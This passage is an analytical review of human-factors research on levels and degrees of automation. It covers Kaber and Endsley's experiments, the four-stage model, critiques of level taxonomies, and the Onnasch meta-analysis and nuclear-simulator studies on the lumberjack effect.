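Adding help with strategy made performance worse. Students dealt with fewer boxes at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where they and the computer both generated options, than at levels 2 and 3. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, joint generation gave significantly worse performance than leaving the options entirely to the person or entirely to the computer. Kaber and Endsley suggest that it may have overloaded the students. That makes sense in a fast game, because a player who can still make her own plan now also has the computer's plans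 to read. Bainbridge had described the same problem with computer aids whose advice operators felt they had to check.

Who selected the option made little difference. Students did about equally well at level 5, where the person chose, level 6, where the person and the computer both did, and level 8, where the computer did. They also did about equally well at levels 7 and 9, where the computer generated all the options and the only difference was who chose.

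The results look different if we count the boxes that students missed instead of the boxes they dealt with. Students let the most boxes expire under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. Level 8 involves joint generation, which looked poor when we counted boxes dealt with but was among the best at preventing missed boxes. A warehouse manager might care most about how many orders get processed, while the operator of our refinery would want to know how many alarms went unanswered.

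### Recovering after a failure

Level 3, batch processing, was one of the two best levels while the automation worked but one of the two worst when it failed. Students who had been using batch processing or automated decision making took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the advance queue, because students who were lining up the next several boxes were thinking ahead and were slow to notice that the computer had stopped working.

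According to the 1999 abstract, removing people from implementation harms recovery, but the levels suggest a more specific problem. Kaber and Endsley single out levels 3 and 8, although the computer also did all the implementing at levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Endsley said in her talk that people were slowest to recover when they could queue tasks in advance. Students under full automation, who had been doing nothing, were not the slowest. What people were thinking about when the automation failed seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they were carrying out the tasks themselves.

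This finding is useful because queues are common. A pilot who programs the next six waypoints, or a machinist who loads a day's cutting instructions, has made all the decisions personally and may feel fully in charge, but made them some time before the machine carries them out.

### More awareness with more automation

The awareness results did not match the theory. The level of automation did not significantly affect the students' perception of the boxes or their projections of what would happen next, but it did affect their comprehension, which here meant knowing which tasks had priority and which were complete. Students understood the game better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at any other level, including manual control. These were the four levels at which the person did not have to choose an option alone. Workload was also lower when the computer took over the choice.

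In the navigation experiment, comprehension had fallen as automation increased. Kaber and Endsley attribute the reversal in the game to workload. Students who had to watch the boxes, think of strategies and choose among them may have had little time left to take in the state of the game. They would have had more time when the computer made the choice.

The two results are compatible if automation affects understanding in two ways. It removes the need to think about the situation, which reduces understanding, but it also frees time to think about it, which can increase understanding. Understanding would then fall in tasks with time to spare, such as choosing a route, and rise in frantic ones. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, because neither varied how busy people were at the same level of automation, but it fits Endsley's view that people need to be involved without being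 overloaded.

The short trials may also have made the highest levels of automation look better than they would in longer use. A student can watch a computer play a game with real interest for ten minutes, which is too short a time for Bainbridge's vigilance problem to appear, and something was always happening in this game.

The table sets the results of the 1999 experiment side by side.

| What the experimenters measured | Levels that did well | Levels that did badly |
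|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with while the automation worked | 2 and 3 | 1, and those with joint generation (4, 5, 6 and 8) |
| Boxes that expired | 7 and 8 | 1 |
| Recovery and manual play after a failure | Those where the person still took part in implementing | 3 and 8 |
| Comprehension of the game | 6, 8, 9 and 10 | 1 to 5, and 7 |

No level does well in every row. Level 8 does well in two rows and badly in two others. Level 2 may be the safest choice for someone who cares about both routine performance and recovery, but it is close to manual control and did not notably improve comprehension.

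### From boxes to robots

For his doctoral research, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, Kaber had another thirty people play a similar game and monitor a gauge. Batch processing again produced the best overall performance. He and Endsley used those data again in a 2004 article on the effects of changing the level of automation during work.

In 2000 Kaber, Onal and Endsley applied the levels to a simulated telerobot, the kind of remotely operated machine for which Sheridan and Verplank had written their scale. While the automation worked, higher levels improved performance and lowered reported workload. When it failed, operators who had worked at intermediate levels had better awareness and controlled the robot better by hand.

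This experiment supports Endsley's original argument more clearly than her others, because it shows that automation helps in normal operation but that too much of it does harm when something goes wrong. Its results also differ from those of the boxes experiment, in which comprehension was as good under full automation as at any other level. A designer therefore cannot assume that awareness results from one task will hold in another, even when the studies share the same ten levels and some of the same experimenters.

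Most of these participants were students or other people without professional experience of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested twelve professional pilots instead, though it didn't use Endsley's levels. The pilots had to track a target, monitor the system and fire at enemies in a flight simulation. The computer helped only with the firing. In the partial condition, it found and identified the enemy, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In the full condition, the computer handled the whole firing task.

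The pilots tracked worse in the fully manual condition than in either automated one, although they always did the tracking by hand. Automated help with another task had evidently freed attention for tracking. Tracking error also differed between partial and full automation, so leaving the final decision to the pilot affected work outside that decision. These effects would not show up in a study of a single task.

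### Applying the levels to an airliner

A NASA-funded team at Mississippi State University and Endsley's company, SA Technologies, put the scale to a harder test by trying to place the automatic flight modes of an airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, on it. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (1999) describes how the team studied Delta Air Lines' pilot manual, visited the airline's training centre and consulted experienced MD-11 pilots. They sorted each flight-control task into one of the four functions. For each mode, they then worked out whether the pilot or the computer was responsible for each task, and looked for the level with the same division of responsibility.

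Most of the modes were at low levels and often helped pilots only to implement their decisions. To study the higher levels, the team had to imagine an expert system in the flight computer that could write flight plans, judge how safe and efficient they were, and choose the best one.

This is a surprising description of an aircraft that could fly itself for hours, but it follows from how the scale works. A pilot who types in a route has generated and selected the plan, however long the computer then spends flying it. The scale measures who made the decision but not how many minutes or miles it covers. An autopilot that holds a heading until the pilot changes it and a flight computer that follows a six-hour route may therefore get similar ratings, even though they give the pilot very different opportunities to fall out of the loop.

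By 2000 the team had built a simulator with five of the levels. Kaber matched batch processing to the modes that hold a speed, heading or altitude, and decision support to programming a flight plan through the control unit. Under supervisory control, the computer flew the aircraft but the pilot could intervene and program a new plan, while under full automation the pilot had no part in controlling it.

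The planned experiment would put private pilots into a recreation of the flight that crashed near Cali. They would have to deal with a late runway change and recover from a wrong flight path under heavy time pressure. The team prepared about 45 SAGAT questions: 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection. Airline pilots would need a different scenario in a follow-up study, because they already knew what had gone wrong at Cali. Kaber's report predates the tests, so it shows how to apply the levels to a cockpit but has no data on how they affected pilots.

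The Cali crew entered a beacon into their flight computer and let the aircraft fly towards it. On Kaber's reading of the MD-11, this kind of programming belongs at level 5, in the middle of the scale, so an intermediate level of automation did not keep that crew in the loop.

### Should designers prefer the middle?

Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels were useful, and they expected the benefits to carry over to foundries, nuclear power stations and refineries. Their evidence supports part of this. In the navigation task, understanding was worst under full automation, and intermediate levels helped operators cope with telerobot failures. Manual control also had a drawback, since students playing without help let the most boxes expire.

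But "intermediate" covers too many different arrangements to be good advice by itself. Levels 3 and 5 are both intermediate. In the boxes experiment, Level 3 gave excellent routine performance but some of the slowest recoveries, while joint generation hurt performance at Level 5. A designer who asked only for an intermediate level could end up with either problem.

The results better support advice about particular functions. Help with carrying out decisions improved routine performance, and it was safer when people acted on one thing at a time than when they could queue several actions. Asking people to generate options alongside a computer was a disadvantage in a fast task. I am least confident in any rule about who should make the choice, because letting the computer choose improved comprehension in one experiment, while handing over decisions reduced comprehension in another.

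These findings all come from a game in which the computer stopped and the student had to take over, several times within a few minutes. Operators who expect another failure soon will prepare for it, whereas a pilot may go years without one. The game also did not include automation that kept running while making errors, like the autopilot that hid a failing engine over the Pacific. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues examined whether the trade-off between routine performance and recovery holds across other tasks.

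## Can one number describe how automated a system is?

In Endsley and Kaber's experiments, help with carrying out decisions had different effects from help with thinking of options, but a single level from 1 to 10 does not show which kind of help an operator is getting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages and gives each its own level, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

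### The four-stage model

The stages of automation roughly follow the order in which a person handles information. The table applies them to the air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths.

| Stage of automation | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | She asks the pilots for their positions by radio | Radar puts every aircraft on her screen |
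| Analysing it | She judges from the positions whether two paths will cross | A program projects the paths and warns her of a conflict |
| Choosing an action | She works out a change of altitude | The computer picks one |
| Carrying it out | She reads the order to the crew | The computer sends it over a data link |

Sheridan's ten levels fit the third stage best, and the other stages need levels of their own. At a low level of automation in information gathering, a computer might highlight urgent aircraft on a controller's screen, while at a high level it might hide all the others. Both help the controller concentrate, but only highlighting lets her notice an aircraft that the program has wrongly classed as harmless.

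A designer can set the four levels more or less independently. One hospital could have a computer diagnose patients and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another has the doctor diagnose and a computer calculate the dose.

Endsley and Kaber also used four functions but divided the work differently. They combined gathering and analysing information into one function, monitoring, and split choosing an action into generating options and selecting one. The four-stage model is therefore more useful for designing warnings and displays, while Endsley and Kaber's functions are more useful for deciding whether a person should generate options alongside a computer.

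Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how much. The designer proposes a level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, trust and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be, and revises the levels. If a bad choice could kill someone, the designer might fully automate information gathering but set a low level for choosing actions.

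They acknowledged that four stages are a simplification. A controller may decide on a plan first and then look for information that bears on it. The stages also overlap. Hiding harmless aircraft counts as information gathering, but a program has to analyse the traffic to know which aircraft are harmless. Two careful people could therefore give the same system different profiles.

### Putting profiles in order

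To find out whether more automation makes operators worse at taking over, researchers have to say which of two systems is more automated. Degree of automation is an ordering of systems that combines levels and stages. Onnasch and colleagues used it in their meta-analysis and based it on three postulates. Other things being equal, a system is more automated if it has a higher level of automation within a stage or if it automates a later stage. They say it follows that a system with higher levels at more stages is also more automated.

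Suppose each stage has three levels. At level 0 the person does the work alone, at 1 the person and the computer both contribute, and at 2 the computer does it alone. We can then write a profile as four numbers, in the order of the table above.

If a controller's computer tracks the aircraft and predicts conflicts but leaves the rest to her, the system has the profile (2,2,0,0). If the computer also suggests altitude changes, the profile becomes (2,2,1,0). The second system has a higher degree of automation because it is higher at one stage and equal at the other three.

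Suppose that in a remote region with patchy radar, the controller enters some positions by hand and checks some of the paths herself, but the computer suggests altitudes. This system's profile is (1,1,1,0). It has more automation than the (2,2,0,0) system at the third stage and less at the first two. The postulates don't specify how much help with choosing would make up for less help with gathering and analysing, so nobody can use them to rank the two systems.

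Pairs like this are common. Three levels at four stages give 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs of different profiles. One system is at least as high as the other at every stage in only 1,215 of those pairs, or 37.5%. The postulate about later stages ranks some of the remaining pairs. For example, it puts (0,1,0,0) above (1,0,0,0) because both systems have one stage at level 1, and that stage comes later in the first system.

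That postulate can give odd results. Power steering only helps the driver carry out an action, whereas a program that reads an X-ray and names the disease only analyses information. If each fully automates its one stage, power steering has the higher degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues had more typical systems in mind, which automate a late stage in addition to the earlier ones.

None of the 18 studies in their meta-analysis compared two systems that the ordering cannot rank, so the incomplete ordering did not affect the meta-analysis. A designer or regulator may well have to compare such a pair, for example (1,1,1,0) and (2,2,0,0).

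### What an ordering permits

An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The runner-up in a race, for example, may have finished a second or a minute behind the winner. We can replace the numbers on such a scale with any others that keep the same order without losing information.

Adding up a profile is therefore meaningless. With levels of 0, 1 and 2, the profile (2,2,0,0) adds up to 4 and (1,1,1,0) adds up to 3, so the first system appears more automated. But nothing on the scale implies that its steps are equal, so the numbers 0, 3 and 4 would label the same three levels equally well. The totals are then 8 and 9, and the second system appears more automated, even though neither controller's equipment has changed.

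Calling a system half automated is just as meaningless. The profile (1,1,1,1) scores 4 out of 8 with the first set of labels, but 12 out of 16 with the second, which would make the system three-quarters automated.

Researchers can still learn a lot from an ordering. Onnasch and colleagues, for example, used rank-based statistics to check whether performance tends to rise or fall as the degree of automation rises. They ranked conditions within each experiment, so the third-ranked system in one study may not resemble the third-ranked system in another. They doubted that anyone could put stages and levels on a scale with equal intervals.

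Parasuraman and colleagues describe the levels within each stage as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. This is a reasonable way to say that many intermediate designs are possible, but measuring the levels would require a defined unit. An authority weight in shared control has one, because a weight of 0.6 gives the machine twice the share of the steering command that a weight of 0.3 does. But it measures only the machine's share of that command and doesn't show who chose the destination.

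### Automation changes the work

If the controller's employer installs the program that predicts conflicts, the level for analysis goes from 0 to 2. Judged by the levels, she has lost one of her four jobs, but the change also gives her new ones. She has to learn how far ahead the program looks and decide whether a warning is false. She also needs a new way to build up her picture of the traffic, which she used to do by searching for conflicts herself.

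The "substitution myth" is critics' name for the belief that a designer can move a function to a machine without otherwise changing the work. Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked it in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. Dekker and Woods argue that asking how much people and machines each do cannot lead to progress, because automation has qualitative effects, transforming what people do and forcing them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods prefer to ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

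Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of this. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is why they have designers ask about workload and skill before choosing a level. The objection does not undermine the experiments that compare two levels, because these also measure people doing the changed work, including any new tasks.

This objection is stronger against a designer who uses a profile to plan a system that doesn't exist yet. The profile has no place for tasks such as checking false warnings, and nothing in it would prompt the designer to look for them.

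### One mission, many levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, objected to "levels of autonomy" on more practical grounds. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, reviewed many studies of these levels that the Department of Defense had paid for. The report found them "not particularly helpful" for design and even "counter-productive", because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. In a briefing, the board recommended that the department abandon its efforts to define levels.

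The task force thought the department was using too little automation. It described automatic take-off and landing, and automatic return to base, as proven but underused. It also objected that levels wrongly imply that engineers can design a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission.

A surveillance drone might take off and fly between waypoints by itself while a person on the ground points the camera. If the drone carries a weapon, a person may have to approve firing it. If the radio link fails, the drone flies home without human approval. No single level of automation describes the whole flight, or even a moment when the computer is steering and a person is moving the camera.

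The task force proposed a framework with three views. The first shows how the division of work changes between phases of a mission. The second covers the people at different ranks who depend on the system, since a commander and a camera operator need different things from it. The third sets out the trade-offs in a design, so that buyers can see what they give up for each gain.

Defenders of levels can answer the point about missions. Sheridan and Verplank rated a single decision, and the task force itself said that readers often misinterpreted their scale. An engineer could write separate profiles for steering, the camera and the weapon in each phase of the flight. These would be accurate but would fill a large table, much like the task force's own view of the mission over time. The two sides disagree less here than the word "abandon" suggests, though a table of profiles would still not describe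 how the operator and the computer work together.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the task force's findings in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) and added their own objections. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA did not fully use the abilities of its early Mars rovers because a mistake would have been so expensive, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. Letting an incapable machine direct itself is more dangerous.

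Sheridan's levels mostly describe self-directedness. A computer that acts and then reports is at level 7 whether it is nearly always right or wrong half the time. This is reasonable, since Parasuraman and colleagues' method treats reliability separately and no scale has to measure everything. But a regulator who knows only a system's level can't tell whether the system is reliable enough to be given that much freedom.

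These criticisms come from a fairly small group of researchers. David Woods co-wrote both the 2002 paper and the 2013 article, and Johnson and Bradshaw had already criticised the ten levels in 2011. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together.

### Mapping who depends on whom

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offer coactive design as an alternative. It starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other. The designer breaks a task down into the abilities it requires and asks, for each one, whether each party can do it alone and reliably, can do it with some errors, needs help, or cannot do it at all. The designer then works out how one party could make up for the other's weaknesses, and what each would have to see, predict and be able to influence for that to work.

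The table below applies this to the task of choosing a new altitude for the controller's northbound aircraft and moving the aircraft to it. The entries are illustrative.

| What the task needs | Computer | Controller | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding altitudes free of other traffic | Reliable alone | Able, but slower and with some errors | A display of every free altitude |
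| Knowing where the air is rough | Unable, because it does not receive pilots' spoken reports | Able, if a pilot has told her | A quick way for her to mark an altitude as unsuitable |
| Choosing one | Able, but needs her information about turbulence | Able, but benefits from the computer's list | A proposal that changes as soon as she marks an altitude |
| Sending the order | Reliable alone | Reliable alone | A sign that tells each whether the other has sent it |
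| Checking that the crew complies | Quick to detect a wrong altitude | Able to ask the crew why | A prompt alert and an open radio channel |

The row about rough air is the useful one because it leads the designer to add an input that lets the controller enter information the computer cannot get by itself. Systems with and without this input could both be at level 5, where the computer proposes an altitude and waits for approval. Without the input, the controller could only keep rejecting proposals until a suitable one appeared, or work out an altitude by hand.

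Bradshaw and colleagues say that a good team member, whether human or machine, must be able to observe, understand and predict what the others are doing. Woods calls the opposite "strong silent automation", which does its job well but doesn't give people the signals they need to anticipate or redirect it.

Coactive design takes more work than assigning a level. The table needs five rows for one decision, and a control room handles hundreds of kinds of decisions. The method also requires data on what each party can do and on the planned flow of work, as Kaber (2019) notes in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. The designer can also overlook a dependence, just as the user of a profile can overlook a new task.

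Reusable diagrams might save some of this effort. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe one kind, called Team Design Patterns, which map the roles, responsibilities and coordination in a team of people and machines.

An interdependence table can help improve one design, but it does not rank systems, so a researcher cannot use it alone to determine whether operators lose awareness as automation increases. Degree of automation is meant to support predictions of this kind across many designs.

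### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on problems with types and levels of automation, together with replies from other researchers. Kaber had built the ten-level scale with Endsley. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he made several conceptual criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question.

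He was also troubled by conflicting experimental results. He wrote that if researchers cannot connect what they observe to the theory behind the levels, the descriptions "have little import in terms of systems design".

Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed. Each level would come with an account of how it affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. A designer could then look up the likely consequences of choosing a particular level.

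Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that it might be time to drop the idea. They doubted that anyone would ever collect enough data to fill in Kaber's descriptions, and quoted Price's 1985 warning about the data needed to predict human performance: "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." They also saw no reason to expect more detail to make unsuccessful predictions succeed.

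Christopher Wickens, one of the creators of the four-stage model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Kaber summarises him as arguing that the model has to account for jumps in how people respond as automation increases.

In slides for NASA, Wickens says that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. He thinks that letting operators see what the automation is doing (transparency) can reduce the problems while keeping the benefits. On this view, a designer uses the degree of automation to judge how serious a failure might be and where transparency is most needed. This is a more modest use than looking up the effects of a particular level, and the designer only has to rank designs from less to more automated.

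The dispute is then about whether the ordering predicts anything in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used non-students, and in one of those four the military participants worked outside their expertise. They accept that the findings may support useful predictions for simple work, but they object to applying them to control rooms and cockpits, where their own simulator research had given them little confidence in such models.

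A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels of automation. After using them in training and operations, some concluded that the definitions were based on a simple hierarchy that doesn't exist, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately and in different combinations. These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

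The airlines had run into the same difficulty that arises in ranking (1,1,1,0) against (2,2,0,0). A cockpit with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off cannot be ranked above or below one with the autopilot off and the automatic throttle on. Jamieson and Skraaning recognise that separate scales for separate functions would solve this, but they warn that if researchers keep adding scales, they may end up describing each arrangement individually, with no general predictions to offer a designer. I find this their strongest argument because it applies to the profile as well as to the single number.

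Their other example is weaker. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. The speaker asked only one room of engineers, and the question was about whether levels help people build drilling equipment. Even if they don't, levels could still predict how operators respond to a failure.

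Kaber had also argued that designers should keep using levels until they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning reject this because the lack of an alternative does not make a method predict any better, and keeping a bad method may discourage people from looking for a better one. They say levels do not help answer some questions from their work on highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should handle that communication or the whole crew should hear it.

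Endsley treated levels as one part of a larger model. Kaber describes her reply, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, as defending the usefulness of levels while calling for a model that covers more of the design. Endsley had such a model, called the Human-Autonomy System Oversight model. In slides titled *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she sets the level beside other choices, such as which function to automate and when. The model also covers the operator's attention and engagement. It has room for the nuclear designers' questions but does not necessarily answer them.

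Sheridan was more sceptical than either Endsley or Wickens. EE World quotes him as saying that making a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he also said levels of automation were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". If he is right, Jamieson and Skraaning are criticising levels for failing to do something their inventor never intended. Kaber's look-up table, however, would use levels to prescribe designs.

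Other contributors thought levels were not enough on their own. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what now, but designers also need to know who could do it if circumstances changed. Catherine Burns proposed combining degree of automation with a detailed analysis of the work itself. Christopher Miller thought dividing a complicated interaction into discrete levels can reveal some causes and effects but loses details that a designer needs.

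In his 2019 review of the exchange, Kaber suggested using different methods at different points in a project. A team would start with levels to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, and use degree of automation to consider what would happen if the automation failed. It would use coactive design for detailed work and prototype tests. This is sensible if a rough ordering gives the team a better starting point than its own experience. Whether it does depends on how well the degree of automation predicts what operators know and do when the automation fails.

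## Does more automation cost operators their situation awareness?

Wickens and his colleagues claim that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

Loss of situation awareness is a large part of the explanation, because an operator who is out of the loop is poorly prepared to take over when the computer fails. Wickens adds in his slides for NASA that the harm should be greatest the first time the automation fails.

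Some experiments had found this trade-off and others had not, but most were too small to settle the matter on their own. In their 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

### Turning experiments into ranks

The experiments measured performance in different ways. One measured how quickly people identified a fault, and another how accurately they made decisions with a computer's advice. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could not average them. They instead ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome.

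Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation. If performance differs significantly between every two conditions, the worst gets rank 1, the next 2 and the best 3. If high automation beats the other two but they do not differ significantly, those two each get 1.5.

Onnasch and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A pair of conditions agrees if the one with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Four conditions make six pairs, so if five agree and one disagrees, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about .67. A tau of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ties require an adjustment to the formula, which gives a tau of .82 for the tied example above.

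Tau shows the direction of an effect but not its size. If operators recover more slowly at every higher degree of automation, tau is −1 whether each step adds two seconds or two minutes to their recovery.

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome, weighting every experiment equally, and used a t test to check whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted. The table gives their averages and t values. The last column, calculated from t and the number of experiments, gives the probability of a result at least this strong in the predicted direction if automation had no effect.

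| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | t | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 4.03 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | −2.18 | .03 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.24 | −1.28 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | −1.81 | .05 |

Routine performance is how well the operator and the machine perform the task together while the automation works. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator performs the task after the automation fails. In these experiments, the automation failed completely.

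There is strong evidence that more automation improves routine performance, which rose in 12 of the 16 experiments and fell in only one. This is not very surprising, since people rarely build automation that does worse than an unaided person. The evidence for the drawbacks is much weaker.

### How solid is the loss of awareness?

Awareness fell as automation increased in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Onnasch and colleagues reported a p-value of .049, just under the usual 5% limit. But their t was 1.809, and with eleven experiments it must reach 1.812 to be significant at 5%. This small difference should not change anyone's mind, but calling the result "significant" is generous. The critical values in their table are lower because they correspond to a 10% limit.

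They also used a one-tailed test, which tests only whether automation reduces awareness. Two experiments found that it increased awareness, so a two-tailed test seems fairer, and its p-value would be about .10. The average depends heavily on single experiments. A study by Li and colleagues, unpublished at the time, had a tau of −1 for awareness. Without it, the average shrinks from −.29 to −.22 and the one-tailed p-value rises to about .10.

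These calculations do not rule out a loss of situation awareness, because Onnasch and colleagues counted every non-significant difference as a tie, even where a small experiment could have missed a real effect. Endsley later pointed out that one of the experiments that found no effect had six participants and another had three at each level of automation. Experiments that small would miss all but the largest losses of awareness.

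Another problem is how Onnasch and colleagues assessed awareness. They accepted direct measures such as SAGAT, but also indirect signs of poor awareness, such as failing to notice a problem the automation had missed or following its bad advice. An operator may understand the situation and still follow bad advice because she trusts the computer's judgement over her own. One of their four experiments that showed no effect on awareness was a study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman, which, according to Endsley, did not measure awareness at all.

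The workload result is weaker still. Onnasch and colleagues gave a p-value of .056, but a t of −1.28 from twelve experiments corresponds to about .11, and the result did not meet even the lenient threshold in their table. Reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. They listed Endsley and Kaber's game with the moving boxes among the two increases, even though Endsley and Kaber had reported lower workload when the computer took over the choice. If that entry has the wrong sign, the average would be about −.38, and the evidence that automation reduces workload would be considerably stronger.

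### A boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues thought their most important finding was that the harm begins when automation goes beyond gathering or analysing information and helps choose or carry out an action. In six experiments they picked out that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The average for return-to-manual performance across all the experiments that measured it was −.34.

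They explained this with the "generation effect", the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. A controller who has to choose a new altitude must think about the surrounding traffic, so she still understands it if the computer fails. If the computer suggests or makes the choice, she may never develop that understanding. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. They doubted the simpler advice that intermediate levels are best, because they found no degree of automation below which adding more was free of risk.

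But only two of the six experiments, Manzey and colleagues (2012) and Reichenbach and colleagues (2011), measured return-to-manual performance. Their taus were −.82 and −1, which average to about −.9. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. A general rule about where to stop automating needs support from more than one group, though the overlap does not make these results wrong.

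These two experiments also account for much of the overall result for recovery. The average tau for the other seven is about −.17 (one-tailed p of about .14), which still suggests worse recovery with more automation, but not clearly.

The awareness data did not show the boundary either. Three of the six experiments had such data. Awareness fell in one and did not change in the other two, for an average of about −.24, slightly weaker than the average for all eleven. If the generation effect explains the poor recoveries, we would expect awareness to fall more in these experiments.

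In Endsley and Kaber's boxes game, by contrast, students understood the game better when the computer made or shared the choice. The meta-analysis gives this experiment a tau of .60 for awareness and .03 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues left it out of the boundary comparison, presumably because the computer helped students act at every automated level. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when automation first moves from information to action. It still counts against the explanation, because under that explanation students who handed over the choice should have understood less.

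The results did not seem to depend on whether participants were students or experts, or whether they had one task or several. But with only 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues were unlikely to detect any but large differences. They were reluctant to conclude that better displays do not help, for example, even though they found no sign in their data that they do. None of the experiments trained participants to deal with automation failures.

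### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning called four of their simulator studies steps "on the road to disillusionment". Their 2019 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, compared the predictions of the lumberjack effect with results from licensed operating crews.

Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system to test pressure relief valves in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew worked once without automation and once at each of three degrees of automation.

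The crew first spent about half an hour opening and closing 16 small pilot valves and checking that the relief valves controlled by them closed afterwards. One relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to stop the flow. The experimenters then introduced another problem, such as a leak, that activated the relief system. With the valve still stuck, the plant could cool too fast and lose coolant unless the crew closed the block valve quickly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

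After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements, such as pressures or temperatures, had been to what happened. Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness by how closely these ratings agreed with the judgements of experts on running the plant.

Awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for 30% of the variation in scores (p = .01). Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the stuck valve. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

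### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their conclusions. In 2024 they published a longer rejoinder that gives many details of the experiment.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure was a stuck relief valve, not a fault in the procedure system, which neither gave bad advice nor broke down. A system that helps people manage faults and keeps working might well help them more when it is more automated. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the procedure system could not proceed past the stuck valve, so the crew effectively lost its help and had to deal with the valve themselves. Endsley agreed with the other four objections but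 rejected this one because many real automation failures look like this.

Their objection to the awareness measure is harder to answer. A crew member can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what SAGAT would test. Ratings of importance also partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which an experienced operator has before the scenario starts. And operators gave the ratings after the scenario, so the ratings might reflect what the crew had worked out by the end rather than what it knew when the valve stuck.

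Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness has been validated enough for this kind of plant. Their own measure grew out of earlier work in the same research programme that tracked whether operators looked at the important parts of their displays, and they wanted to avoid interrupting the crews. They also called the objection inconsistent, since Onnasch and colleagues had accepted errors as signs of poor awareness. They have a point, but the inconsistency is a reason to doubt both sets of awareness results more. Their experiment gives good reason to think that crews with more automation could say what had mattered. It is unclear whether these crews also knew more about the current state of the plant.

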